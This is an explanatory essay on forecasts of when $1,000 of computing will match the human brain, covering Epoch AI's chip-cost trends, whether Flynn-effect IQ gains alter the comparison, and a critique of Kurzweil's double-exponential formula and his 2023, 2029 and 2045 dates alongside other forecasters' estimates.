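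In 2000, Kurzweil's chart switches from counting ordinary processor operations to counting the simpler calculations that neural networks use. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper, which he estimated was equivalent to about six years of progress. The substitution may be reasonable, since the strength of a synapse seems to carry no more than about five bits of information. But the saving from simpler operations can't be repeated indefinitely, because a number can't be shorter than one bit. Forecasters should therefore treat it as a one-time gain and leave it out of the growth rate.

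Epoch AI partly corrects for precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations a second, and the same if it performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Shorter formats can still score higher after this correction. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, scores the same for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, but only an eighth as much for 64-bit numbers.

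### Current growth in chips and clusters

Using this measure, Epoch AI calculated that buyers of AI chips got an average of 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second for each dollar they spent in early 2023, and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The later figure is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

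Three years is a short period for estimating a trend, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

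Epoch AI's figures describe the average purchase, using peak speeds and purchase prices. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025. Part of this advantage arises because Google had its chips made for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google paid its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Earlier studies mostly found slower growth. In Epoch AI's comparison of previous estimates, the doubling time for performance per dollar ranges from 2.3 years, for ordinary processors, to 4.4 years.

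The largest clusters of AI chips have grown much faster, mainly because companies spend more on them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only 25% a year, doubling every three years. Larger budgets produced about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

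According to Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. As a result, the computing power sold each quarter rose about 40-fold.

| What is growing | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
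| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 months |
| Hardware cost of those supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 12 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data center | Since August 2024 | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest single data center | Since mid-2024 | 10 months |

The last two rows come from Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They imply that computing per watt doubles about every two years, and that most of the recent growth at the largest sites comes from using more electricity.

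If a $1,000 computer has a hundredth of the computing power estimated for a brain, it would take 11 years to close the gap at a doubling every 1.7 years. Applying the leading supercomputers' nine-month doubling time would wrongly shorten the forecast to five years. Even the largest machines can sustain that faster rate only while their owners keep doubling what they spend. If the trends to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

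## IQ gains set against computing gains

The crossing-date formula assumes that computers improve every year while the brain estimate stays fixed. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade through most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. If the rise meant that people's brains were processing more with each generation, the brain estimate would have to increase too, and the crossing date would be later.

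### How IQ is scored

An IQ score describes how well a person did on a test compared with others of the same age. The publisher of a new test gives it to a large sample, ranks the results, and converts the ranks to scores that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

When publishers revise a test, they set the average of a new sample to 100 again, which hides any change in how well people do. To measure the change, Flynn looked at people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test. If a group averages 100 on the new version and 106 on a version standardized 20 years earlier, people in general have gained six points in 20 years. He also compared different generations on the same test. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn recalls receiving data in November 1984 that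 showed enormous gains by Dutch men in a single generation. Dutch conscripts gained about 21 points between 1952 and 1982.

Either method can mislead, because a new version may differ in content and a later sample may include different kinds of people. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) between 1957 and 1999. Children born ten years later scored about three points higher, and average scores mostly fell when a new version came in, as they should if people had improved since the old version.

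### The size of the gains

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021) reports that two large meta-analyses found IQ gains of about three points a decade over the past century. Trahan and colleagues (2014) found 2.93 points and no sign of a slowdown. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), with data on nearly four million people, found 2.8 points for overall IQ and a slower rise in recent decades. They also found that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 4.1 points a decade, compared with 2.1 points for crystallized intelligence, which draws on what a person has already learned.

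The gains on individual subtests differ even more. By Flynn's figures, American children gained about 18 points overall on the WISC over 55 years. They gained 24 on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only about three on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information (general knowledge). In Louisville, the biggest gain between birth cohorts was on Coding, a timed test of copying symbols according to a key. Coding scores rose by the equivalent of 5.2 IQ points a decade, while Vocabulary showed no significant gain by either method.

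This unevenness helps show whether general intelligence, or g, rose. Psychologists use g as a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one subtest to do well on the others. Some subtests reflect g more strongly than others, and if g had risen, scores should have risen most on those that reflect it most. Flynn found that Similarities and Information reflect g about equally, yet the gain on Similarities was 12 times the gain on Information. Giangrande and colleagues also found that gains on eight of 11 subtests were out of proportion to the subtests' relation to g, although most of the deviations were small to moderate.

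### Reversals and recent data

In Norway, the rise in IQ scores has reversed. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) describes scores from military conscription tests that covered the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Among first-born sons, average scores rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell.

Some researchers had suggested that the decline was genetic, because parents with low scores were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. The year a brother is born doesn't affect which genes he inherits from his parents, so a genetic decline should appear between families but not within them. They found both the rise and the fall among brothers. The decline within families at first looked smaller than the one between families, but the two matched once they corrected for several distortions. One was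 that a growing number of men had no test score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. Bratsberg and Rogeberg concluded, as they had in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), that something in the environment had changed, though they couldn't tell from their data what it was.

Other Nordic countries had similar reversals. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reports that Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and declined from the early 2000s, while Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined. An earlier review found reversals in seven European countries.

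Scores have kept rising in other groups. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* covers 128,610 people, mostly over 50, in 22 European countries. Interviewers asked them to recall a list of ten words, name as many animals as they could in a minute, and do arithmetic. Between 2005 and 2022, performance improved by the equivalent of 0.9 to 4.0 IQ points a decade, depending on the task. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) examined the newest version of the main Wechsler adult test and found a gain in the United States of only about 1.2 points a decade.

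Flynn had warned that the rise in IQ scores might not last. In Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, he says he was amazed that American scores were still rising at the old rate in the twenty-first century. The later results make it hard to defend a forecast that scores will keep rising everywhere at the twentieth-century rate.

### Staniford's comparison

Stuart Staniford's blog post *Moore's Law vs The Flynn Effect* (2010) set the growth of IQ beside the growth of computing. For people, he used the scores of Norwegian conscripts. He took their average, "rather optimistically", to have risen from 100 in 1954 to 110 in 2002. A 10% rise over 48 years is about 0.2% a year, and at that rate the doubling time is

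48 × log 2 / log 1.1 = 349 years

which Staniford gave as about 350.

For computers, he used the number of transistors that the world's chip industry shipped each year. It rose from just under 10¹⁵ in 1988 to just over 10¹⁸ in 2004, a factor of about 2,000. That is 11 doublings in 16 years, or one every 18 months or a little under. On these figures, transistor shipments doubled about 240 times as fast as IQ.

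Transistor shipments don't correspond very well to the ability of an average conscript, which Staniford used as the human measure. Shipments grow when factories sell more chips as well as when chips improve, so their human counterpart would be the combined ability of everyone alive. Replacing shipments with computing power per dollar would make little difference to the contrast, though, since by Nordhaus's estimates computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year in the same period.

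The 350-year figure is a more serious mistake, because IQ can't have a doubling time. A ratio between two measurements is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. A computer that performs zero operations a second does no computing, so a machine that performs 200 is twice as fast as one that performs 100. An IQ of zero would only mean a score 6.7 standard deviations below average. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, similarly points out that someone with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% but isn't 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100.

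The IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and a test publisher could choose other values without changing the questions or anyone's rank. The table applies Staniford's method to the same gain on four scales.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Average in 1954 | Average in 2002 | "Doubling time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 100 | 110 | 349 years |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 567 | 266 years |
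| 10 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 182 years |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | None, because the starting value is zero |

These scales are all common. Psychologists report WISC subtests on the third, and the fourth is the z-score taught in statistics textbooks. *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs* warns that researchers often make this error without noticing. A raw measurement may have a true zero, but converting it to a z-score discards that zero, so a z-score of 2 isn't twice a z-score of 1.

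It is also unclear what a doubled IQ would mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and far fewer people than that are alive. Calling the average person of the twenty-fourth century twice as intelligent as a conscript of 1954 would mean that this person outranked everyone in 1954, but that ranking does not measure how much more he or she could do.

Using the number of correct answers instead wouldn't fix the calculation. That number has a zero, but it depends on which questions the publisher included. Adding a few very easy questions would raise everyone's score and make the same improvement a smaller percentage.

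The gain of ten points, or two thirds of a standard deviation, is the same on every scale in the table. The average conscript of 2002 would have outscored about three quarters of the conscripts of 1954. But *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) argues that IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they put people in order but that equal differences in score needn't be equal differences in ability. Going from 100 to 110 may therefore be a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 110 to 120.

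### New habits of thought

Flynn showed that treating IQ gains as real improvements in the brain's processing leads to absurd results when the gains are extended into the past. Relative to an average of 100 today, Americans in 1900 would have had an average IQ of 50 to 70, and most would have counted as intellectually disabled. The psychologist David Hambrick told Scientific American that, by a similar calculation for Britain, the average person in 1900 wouldn't have been able to follow the rules of cricket.

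Flynn attributes the gains to people learning to think about different things. A boy in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern boy would say they are both mammals. The Similarities subtest gives full marks for the second answer and none for the first. Flynn also cites interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with Russian peasants in the 1920s. Luria told them that there is always snow at the North Pole and that bears are always white where there is always snow, then asked what color the bears at the North Pole were. They replied that they had only ever seen brown bears. Flynn believes they could reason but didn't see the point of reasoning about a place they had never been.

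He calls the modern habit wearing "scientific spectacles". It helps with Similarities and with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the rule in a series of abstract patterns, where he estimates a gain of five points a decade. It helps much less with everyday vocabulary or arithmetic, which fits the small gains there. It also explains why the gains aren't obvious in daily life. Researchers who compared the practical coping skills of American children with those of a sample tested in 1984 found no improvement in communication or social skills.

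In computing terms, this is closer to new software than to faster hardware. But some proposed causes would change the brain itself. Iodine deficiency, lead and childhood disease can impair its development, and all have become less common in rich countries. People have also grown taller, by more than a centimeter a decade, and their heads and brains seem to have grown too. In Norway, conscripts' scores and height rose together until the late 1980s, when the height gains stopped.

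Nutrition can't easily explain all of the rise in IQ scores. Dutch men who were in the womb or newborn during the famine of 1944 show no dip in their scores at 18. Each extra year of schooling raises scores by one to five points, according to a review of studies on some 600,000 people, but gains remain when researchers compare people with similar amounts of education. Familiarity with tests probably contributes little, since children who retake the same test usually gain only five or six points. The psychologist Joseph Rodgers thinks there must be four or five main causes, because the rise continued through events that should have interrupted any one of them.

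### Whether the scores mean the same thing

Researchers have tried to find out whether the underlying ability rose or only the scores, using statistical tests of measurement invariance. A test is invariant across generations if people with the same underlying ability get the same scores on average, whenever they were born. If children start playing with pattern puzzles at home, their scores on a matrices test may rise even though they are no better at reasoning in general. The test then isn't invariant, and the rise in scores doesn't show how much ability has changed.

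Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, carried out this check on the Norwegian conscription test behind Staniford's figures. The test has three parts (figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning) and has stayed the same since 1954. Average scores rose until 1993, mainly because matrices scores improved. The later decline came mainly from the word and mathematics parts. Neither the rise nor the decline fitted a change in general ability, and Nordmo and colleagues concluded that both reflected specific skills and changes in how the test worked. One suggestion in the Nordic review is that Norwegians now rely on digital tools for calculation and that some of the test's vocabulary is out of date. So the ten-point gain Staniford used to calculate his growth rate probably wasn't a ten-point gain in general intelligence.

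Critics of the Flynn effect have called such gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the word, pointing out that g is a statistical summary of test results and shouldn't be confused with intelligence itself. Brain injuries and iodine deficiency don't lower subtest scores in proportion to g either, and nobody calls those losses hollow. This is a good reason to take the gains seriously as gains in skill, but it doesn't make them a measure of processing power, since a person can learn a skill without their brain getting faster.

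### Memory span and reaction time

Digit span and reaction time are simpler measurements than IQ and closer to what computer engineers measure. Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, a rough measure of how much the mind can hold at a time. Both measurements have a true zero, so it would make sense to say that a score had doubled. For this reason, the psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Haier quotes, wanted to replace IQ with response times in milliseconds.

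Studies of digit span have found small gains or none:

| People tested | Period | Change in digit span |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from ten test standardizations | 1923–2008 | No significant trend |
| Louisville twins | 1957–1999 | No significant change between birth cohorts |
| Dutch standardization samples | 1967/68–1998/99 | Up half a standard deviation |
| 672 schoolchildren | 1974–2002 | No difference |
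| Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers | 1992–2016 | Up 1.6 IQ points a decade, not statistically significant |

The Dutch gain, reported in *Investigating the nature of the Flynn effect* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004), is the largest in the table, but digit span improved less than any other subtest they compared, and only a third as much as Similarities. Their later sample had just 77 people. The Austrian figure, from *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025), covers 204 people in jobs that select for unusual ability, so it may not apply to anyone else.

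Results for other kinds of memory are mixed. The older Europeans remembered more words from a list of ten than earlier participants had, but working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, declined in some studies. Better recall could also come from better strategies, such as grouping related words, so it wouldn't prove that memory capacity had grown.

In 2013 Michael Woodley and colleagues combined studies of simple reaction time going back to Francis Galton's in the 1880s, and argued that people had become slower since Victorian times. They took this as a sign that general intelligence had declined even as IQ scores rose. Critics, including Yulia Dodonova and Yury Dodonov, objected that the old and new studies used different equipment and procedures and couldn't be compared. The objection is strong because the claimed slowing is tens of milliseconds, and a computer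 screen and keyboard alone can add that much delay.

Hambrick, by contrast, told Scientific American he was certain that people are getting faster. Researchers usually discard responses below about 200 milliseconds as too quick to be genuine, and he said they now have to discard more of them. He gave no figures and expected proof once there was enough data. More very fast responses could also mean that more participants are pressing the button before they see the signal.

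The rise in Coding scores in Louisville is perhaps the best evidence for faster processing, since the test is timed. But children can also copy symbols faster because they are more used to pencils, symbols or timed tests. The European study of older adults cites other research in which processing speed remained largely stable. This evidence leaves room for a modest change in mental speed over the last century, but none of it suggests a doubling.

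### Treating the human side as constant

Forecasters can leave IQ gains out of the crossing-date formula. They estimate the brain's processing power from neurons, synapses, energy use and comparisons with software, not from test scores. If people have learned to use the same brain differently, B does not change. Better nutrition may have made brains slightly larger, but a 10% increase in B would delay the crossing by only about three months if computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

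The conclusion holds even if Staniford's growth rate is correct. A $1,000 computer with a hundredth of the brain's processing power catches up in 11.3 years if B stays fixed. If B grows by 0.2% a year, catching up takes about three weeks longer. With the 182-year doubling time in the table, the delay is about six weeks. At the same rate of progress, computers would take more than 22 years to go from the bottom of Carlsmith's range for B to the top.

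The human baseline is less constant when forecasters compare machines with people's test results rather than their brains. At a gain of three points a decade, answers that scored an IQ of 100 against the norms of 1950 would score about 80 against norms set 70 years later. Anyone who reports an AI system's IQ therefore has to state which version of the test it took and which generation of people it was compared with.

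## Kurzweil's formula and the dates it gives

For a given estimate of the brain's processing power, the crossing date depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Most forecasters assume a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil argued in 2001 that it keeps shrinking. He published a model to explain why and a formula to predict how fast.

### Why growth would accelerate

In the model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

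1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use computers to design better ones: dW/dt = c₂V.

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V is proportional to W, so it grows exponentially too, with a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/(c₁c₂).

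That would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the 49 machines Kurzweil plotted curve upward. To get the curve, he adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, the combined power of all the computers that people buy:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W

The solution, as *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives it, has one exponential inside another:

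W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

This is double exponential growth. At any moment W is growing at the rate c₁c₂N, so doubling the spending halves the doubling time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. Kurzweil also considers a more general rule, dW/dt = W^a, which gives the simple model when a = 1. If a were ½, perhaps because each advance made the next one harder to find, knowledge would grow only with the square of time. If a were greater than 1, knowledge would become infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil rejects that case because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But he has no separate measure of knowledge, so he can't check the value of a. He calls his assumptions conservative, since independent innovations, such as a better circuit and a faster algorithm,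 multiply each other's effects. The model has no term for the opposite tendency, which is that engineers find the easiest improvements first.

Kurzweil's second explanation doesn't involve spending. He assumes that knowledge benefits from a network effect, just as the internet becomes more useful to each user when more people join. He adds a term for this effect to get dW/dt = W + W ln W, which also produces a double exponential. Data on the price of computing can't show which explanation is right, or whether either is. He prefers a double exponential because it matches the trend so far, so the model isn't independent evidence that the trend will continue.

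### The fitted curve

Kurzweil's formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power zero, which gives 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5. The result is 10⁻⁵ calculations a second, or a little less than one a day. For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for the brain. The last column of the table follows from the slope of the curve.

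| Year | Cps per $1,000 | Kurzweil's milestone | Doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | One human brain for $1,000 | 0.9 years |
| 2037 | 10²¹ | One human brain for one cent | 0.8 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | | 0.7 years |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | Ten billion human brains for $1,000 | 0.7 years |

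One cent is a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so the 2037 milestone requires 10²¹. In 2001 Kurzweil also gave 2059 as the year when one cent would buy the capacity of the whole human race.

The formula agrees fairly closely with Kurzweil's account of the past. It gives an average doubling time of 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, where he gives three years and two. It agrees less well with his other forecasts. In the 2001 essay he also predicts that personal computers will match the brain by around 2020, but for that year the formula gives only an eighteenth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second he then estimated for the brain.

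The 2023 date depends little on whether acceleration continues after 2000. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years from then on, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2026. Later dates would shift much more, with 10²⁶ moving from 2049 to about 2066. Using an accelerating curve rather than a plain exponential has a larger effect on the 2023 date. A plain exponential through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 doubles every 2.1 years and doesn't reach 10¹⁶ until 2046.

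Accelerating growth in computing power also makes the crossing date depend less on the brain estimate. On this curve, an estimate of 10¹⁴ gives a date of about 2017, and 10¹⁸ gives 2029. Carlsmith's range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, gives dates from 2013 to 2026, a span of 13 years, compared with 27 years if computing power doubles every two years. Even an estimate of 10²¹ gives a date only 14 years later than Kurzweil's own estimate does.

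But the formula doesn't fit the spending explanation. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. If growth were proportional to spending, the world would have spent only 3.4 times as much on computation in 2000 as in 1900, when there were no electronic computers. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that annual spending would rise tenfold by 2030, from about $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under the model, that would cut the doubling time to a tenth of its 2005 value, but the formula cuts it by about a quarter. Either extra spending speeds up progress far less than the model assumes, or something else made growth accelerate.

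### The factor of 100

Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward count neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He thought circuits that compute with continuous voltages under digital control would make neural-network calculations especially cheap.

The formula has no jump in 2000 to mark the change. If its later values count the cheaper calculations, then $1,000 should buy only about 10¹⁴ ordinary operations a second in 2023 and would not buy 10¹⁶ until about 2029. Anyone checking the 2023 forecast therefore has to decide which kind of operation to count.

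The substitution also makes the forecast easier to meet than it looks. The formula requires 22 doublings from 2000 to 2023. If the value for 2000 counts ordinary operations, as the earlier data do, then switching to cheaper ones accounts for between six and seven of them. Better hardware then has to provide the other 15, or one every 18 months.

### From hardware to human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil's 2023 date is for hardware alone. His 2005 book predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who has typed conversations with it and a person won't be able to tell which is which. He also made a bet on this prediction.

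Kurzweil expects the software to come from studying the brain. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases each double about once a year, and researchers already turn the data into working models quickly. He concludes that the software will be ready when it is needed.

AI Impacts objects that this shows only that software progress is fast "in some sense", and doesn't measure it in years or compare it with hardware progress. Calculating a crossing date requires a starting level, a doubling time and a target. Kurzweil gives a doubling time for brain data but doesn't say how much data would be enough, so the six years he puts between affordable hardware and human-level AI in 2029 are a judgment rather than the result of a calculation.

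Kurzweil's expectations about scanning don't make the date seem any more secure. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to record every important detail of the brain would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries, which he expected to be viable by 2030. However, he also described other ways to develop the software, including training large neural networks and having computers learn by reading the world's literature.

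### From hardware to the singularity in 2045

The argument for 2045 compares a year's worth of new computers with the whole human race, which Kurzweil rates at 10²⁶ calculations a second (10¹⁰ brains at 10¹⁶ each). In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, it goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world then spends $1 trillion a year on computation, a billion times as much. The computers it buys each year can perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, as many as all human brains together.
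3. This isn't yet the singularity, because it doesn't expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second. Each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of the human race, and Kurzweil sets the singularity at this point.

Most of this is arithmetic, but the choice of a billion is a judgment. AI Impacts couldn't see why society would be transformed only when computing power exceeds the human race's a billionfold, and not already when it matches it in the early 2030s. The multiple chosen greatly affects the date. With spending at $1 trillion a year, Kurzweil's formula has annual production of computing power equaling the human race's in 2026 and exceeding it a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold in 2049.

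The formula therefore doesn't give 2045 even with Kurzweil's own threshold. In 2045, $1,000 buys 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations a second, about a fortieth of what step 4 requires. Step 1's figure of 10¹⁷, however, is lower than the formula's, which is about 10¹⁹ for 2032. Going from 10¹⁷ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would take 30 doublings, or one every five months, while the formula has one every nine months. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for production in the early 2030s, up to 10²⁹ calculations a second. From there, computing power would have to double every eight months.

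AI Impacts also found smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He counts the computers made in one year when he should count all those in use. This hardly matters if computing power doubles every 0.7 years, because the machines from all earlier years would then add only about 60% to the latest year's output. He also argues that machines will be better than brains of equal capacity because they are more accurate and can run at full power all the time, but these advantages alone don't make a machine better overall.

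Kurzweil has kept both dates. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade, and the singularity of 2045 will consist of people connecting their brains to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent. The description doesn't mention annual computer production.

### Other forecasters' dates

In 1998, Moravec forecast that $1,000 computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he estimated that a typical personal computer was still 10,000 times too slow and that closing the gap would take 20 or 30 years. His brain estimate hadn't changed, but he now expected slower progress. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so his new dates of 2028 to 2038 imply a doubling time of 18 to 27 months. At the one-year doubling time he reported for the 1990s, computers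 would have closed the gap in about 2021. Grace, who dates the revision to 2009, when the article appeared online, knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, made a similar calculation in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He later quoted it in a post for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections and 100 firings a second to get 10¹⁷ operations a second, then reduced this to 10¹⁶ because each figure was a maximum. A top-end personal computer at the time performed about 10¹¹ operations a second. Hall took Moore's law to mean a 300-fold improvement per decade, so closing the 100,000-fold gap would take two decades, until the late 2020s. His rate implies a doubling every 1.2 years. If performance instead doubled every two years, the period Moore gave for components, the gap would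 close in 2040.

Hall thought that about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second would be enough, which is midway between two of Moravec's figures on a logarithmic scale. He expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed in about 2020. Two years after the book, he wrote that graphics processors had already brought such a machine within a hobbyist's reach. He also mentioned the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who insisted that existing computers were already fast enough.

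The table compares these dates with others that Grace and AI Impacts calculated or collected. Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each brain estimate because supercomputer prices were falling faster than those of ordinary computers.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Affordable price | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |
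| Hall, 2007 | 10¹⁶ | Top-end personal computer | Late 2020s |
| Moravec, 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Typical personal computer | 2028–2038 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²⁵ | $1 million | 2044 or 2087 |
| Grace, 2015, with Moravec's brain estimate | 3 × 10¹³ | $100 an hour | 2009 |
| Grace, 2015, with Kurzweil's | 10¹⁶ | $100 an hour | 2019 |
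| Grace, 2015, with Sandberg and Bostrom's | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | $100 an hour | 2027–2055 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | $100 an hour | 2003–2058 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power gives 2009 in one row and the 2030s in another because the rows assume different hardware budgets. Grace's date of 2009 allows $100 an hour for hardware, which AI Impacts equates to a $2.6 million machine that lasts three years. Moravec's date in the 2030s is for a personal computer.

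AI Impacts got its wide range by combining the most favorable values for every input and then the least favorable, and such combinations are unlikely. When its researchers gave each input a probability distribution, the range narrowed to between 2003 and 2039. With a much wider set of brain estimates, the range was 1986 to 2116. The chance that the crossing had already happened was 20% to 40% across the two calculations.

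### Exponential growth or an S-curve

All the later dates assume that exponential growth continues. The physicist Theodore Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. All growth, he argued, follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. The standard equation for such a curve, the logistic, is

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost exactly exponential.

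Modis also suggested that the upward bend appears because Kurzweil divides performance by price, and each may follow its own S-curve. For example, if performance grows 40% a year while the price stays flat at first and later falls 30% a year, growth in performance per dollar rises from 40% to 100% a year. The doubling time then shrinks from about two years to one. On a chart this would look like a double exponential, but the doubling time stops shrinking once the price is falling at its full rate, and it lengthens again when either trend levels off.

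Modis then tried to estimate how far away the ceiling is. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculated that an exponential is 15% above the matching S-curve when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, and he treated this as the point where people can tell the two apart. Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis placed the knee at 7% to 13% of the ceiling for US oil production, world population and transistors per chip. That would leave room for at most a 14-fold increase beyond the knee.

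This estimate is much weaker than the general objection. Modis himself points out that an exponential has no knee, and that where one seems to appear depends on the scale of the chart. He placed the knee for transistors at 3% of the ceiling in 2006 and at 12.5% in 2012, mainly because Moore by then expected three more generations of chips instead of five. Later progress has also exceeded his limit. By Epoch AI's measure, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's AI chips rose 37-fold between 2016 and 2025.

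Kurzweil relies on new technologies taking over as old ones level off. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he gives the example of engineers turning to transistors when they couldn't make vacuum tubes any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. He expects the search for a successor to intensify as the limits of the current technology become obvious.

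Modis answered that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. He also expects a slow period between waves, about as long as the fast period before it. The history of computing doesn't show this pattern. In Nordhaus's data, computing power per dollar doubled every 1.5 to 1.6 years between 1945 and 1965, as vacuum tubes and then transistors took over. The slowest decade after the war was 1975 to 1985, well into the era of integrated circuits.

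In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil concedes that a forecaster may extend an exponential trend only after making sure that technologies exist to support it and won't reach their own limits. The forecast therefore needs an argument about physics and engineering as well as a trend line. In 2001 he held that computing wouldn't approach the limits of matter and energy during this century.

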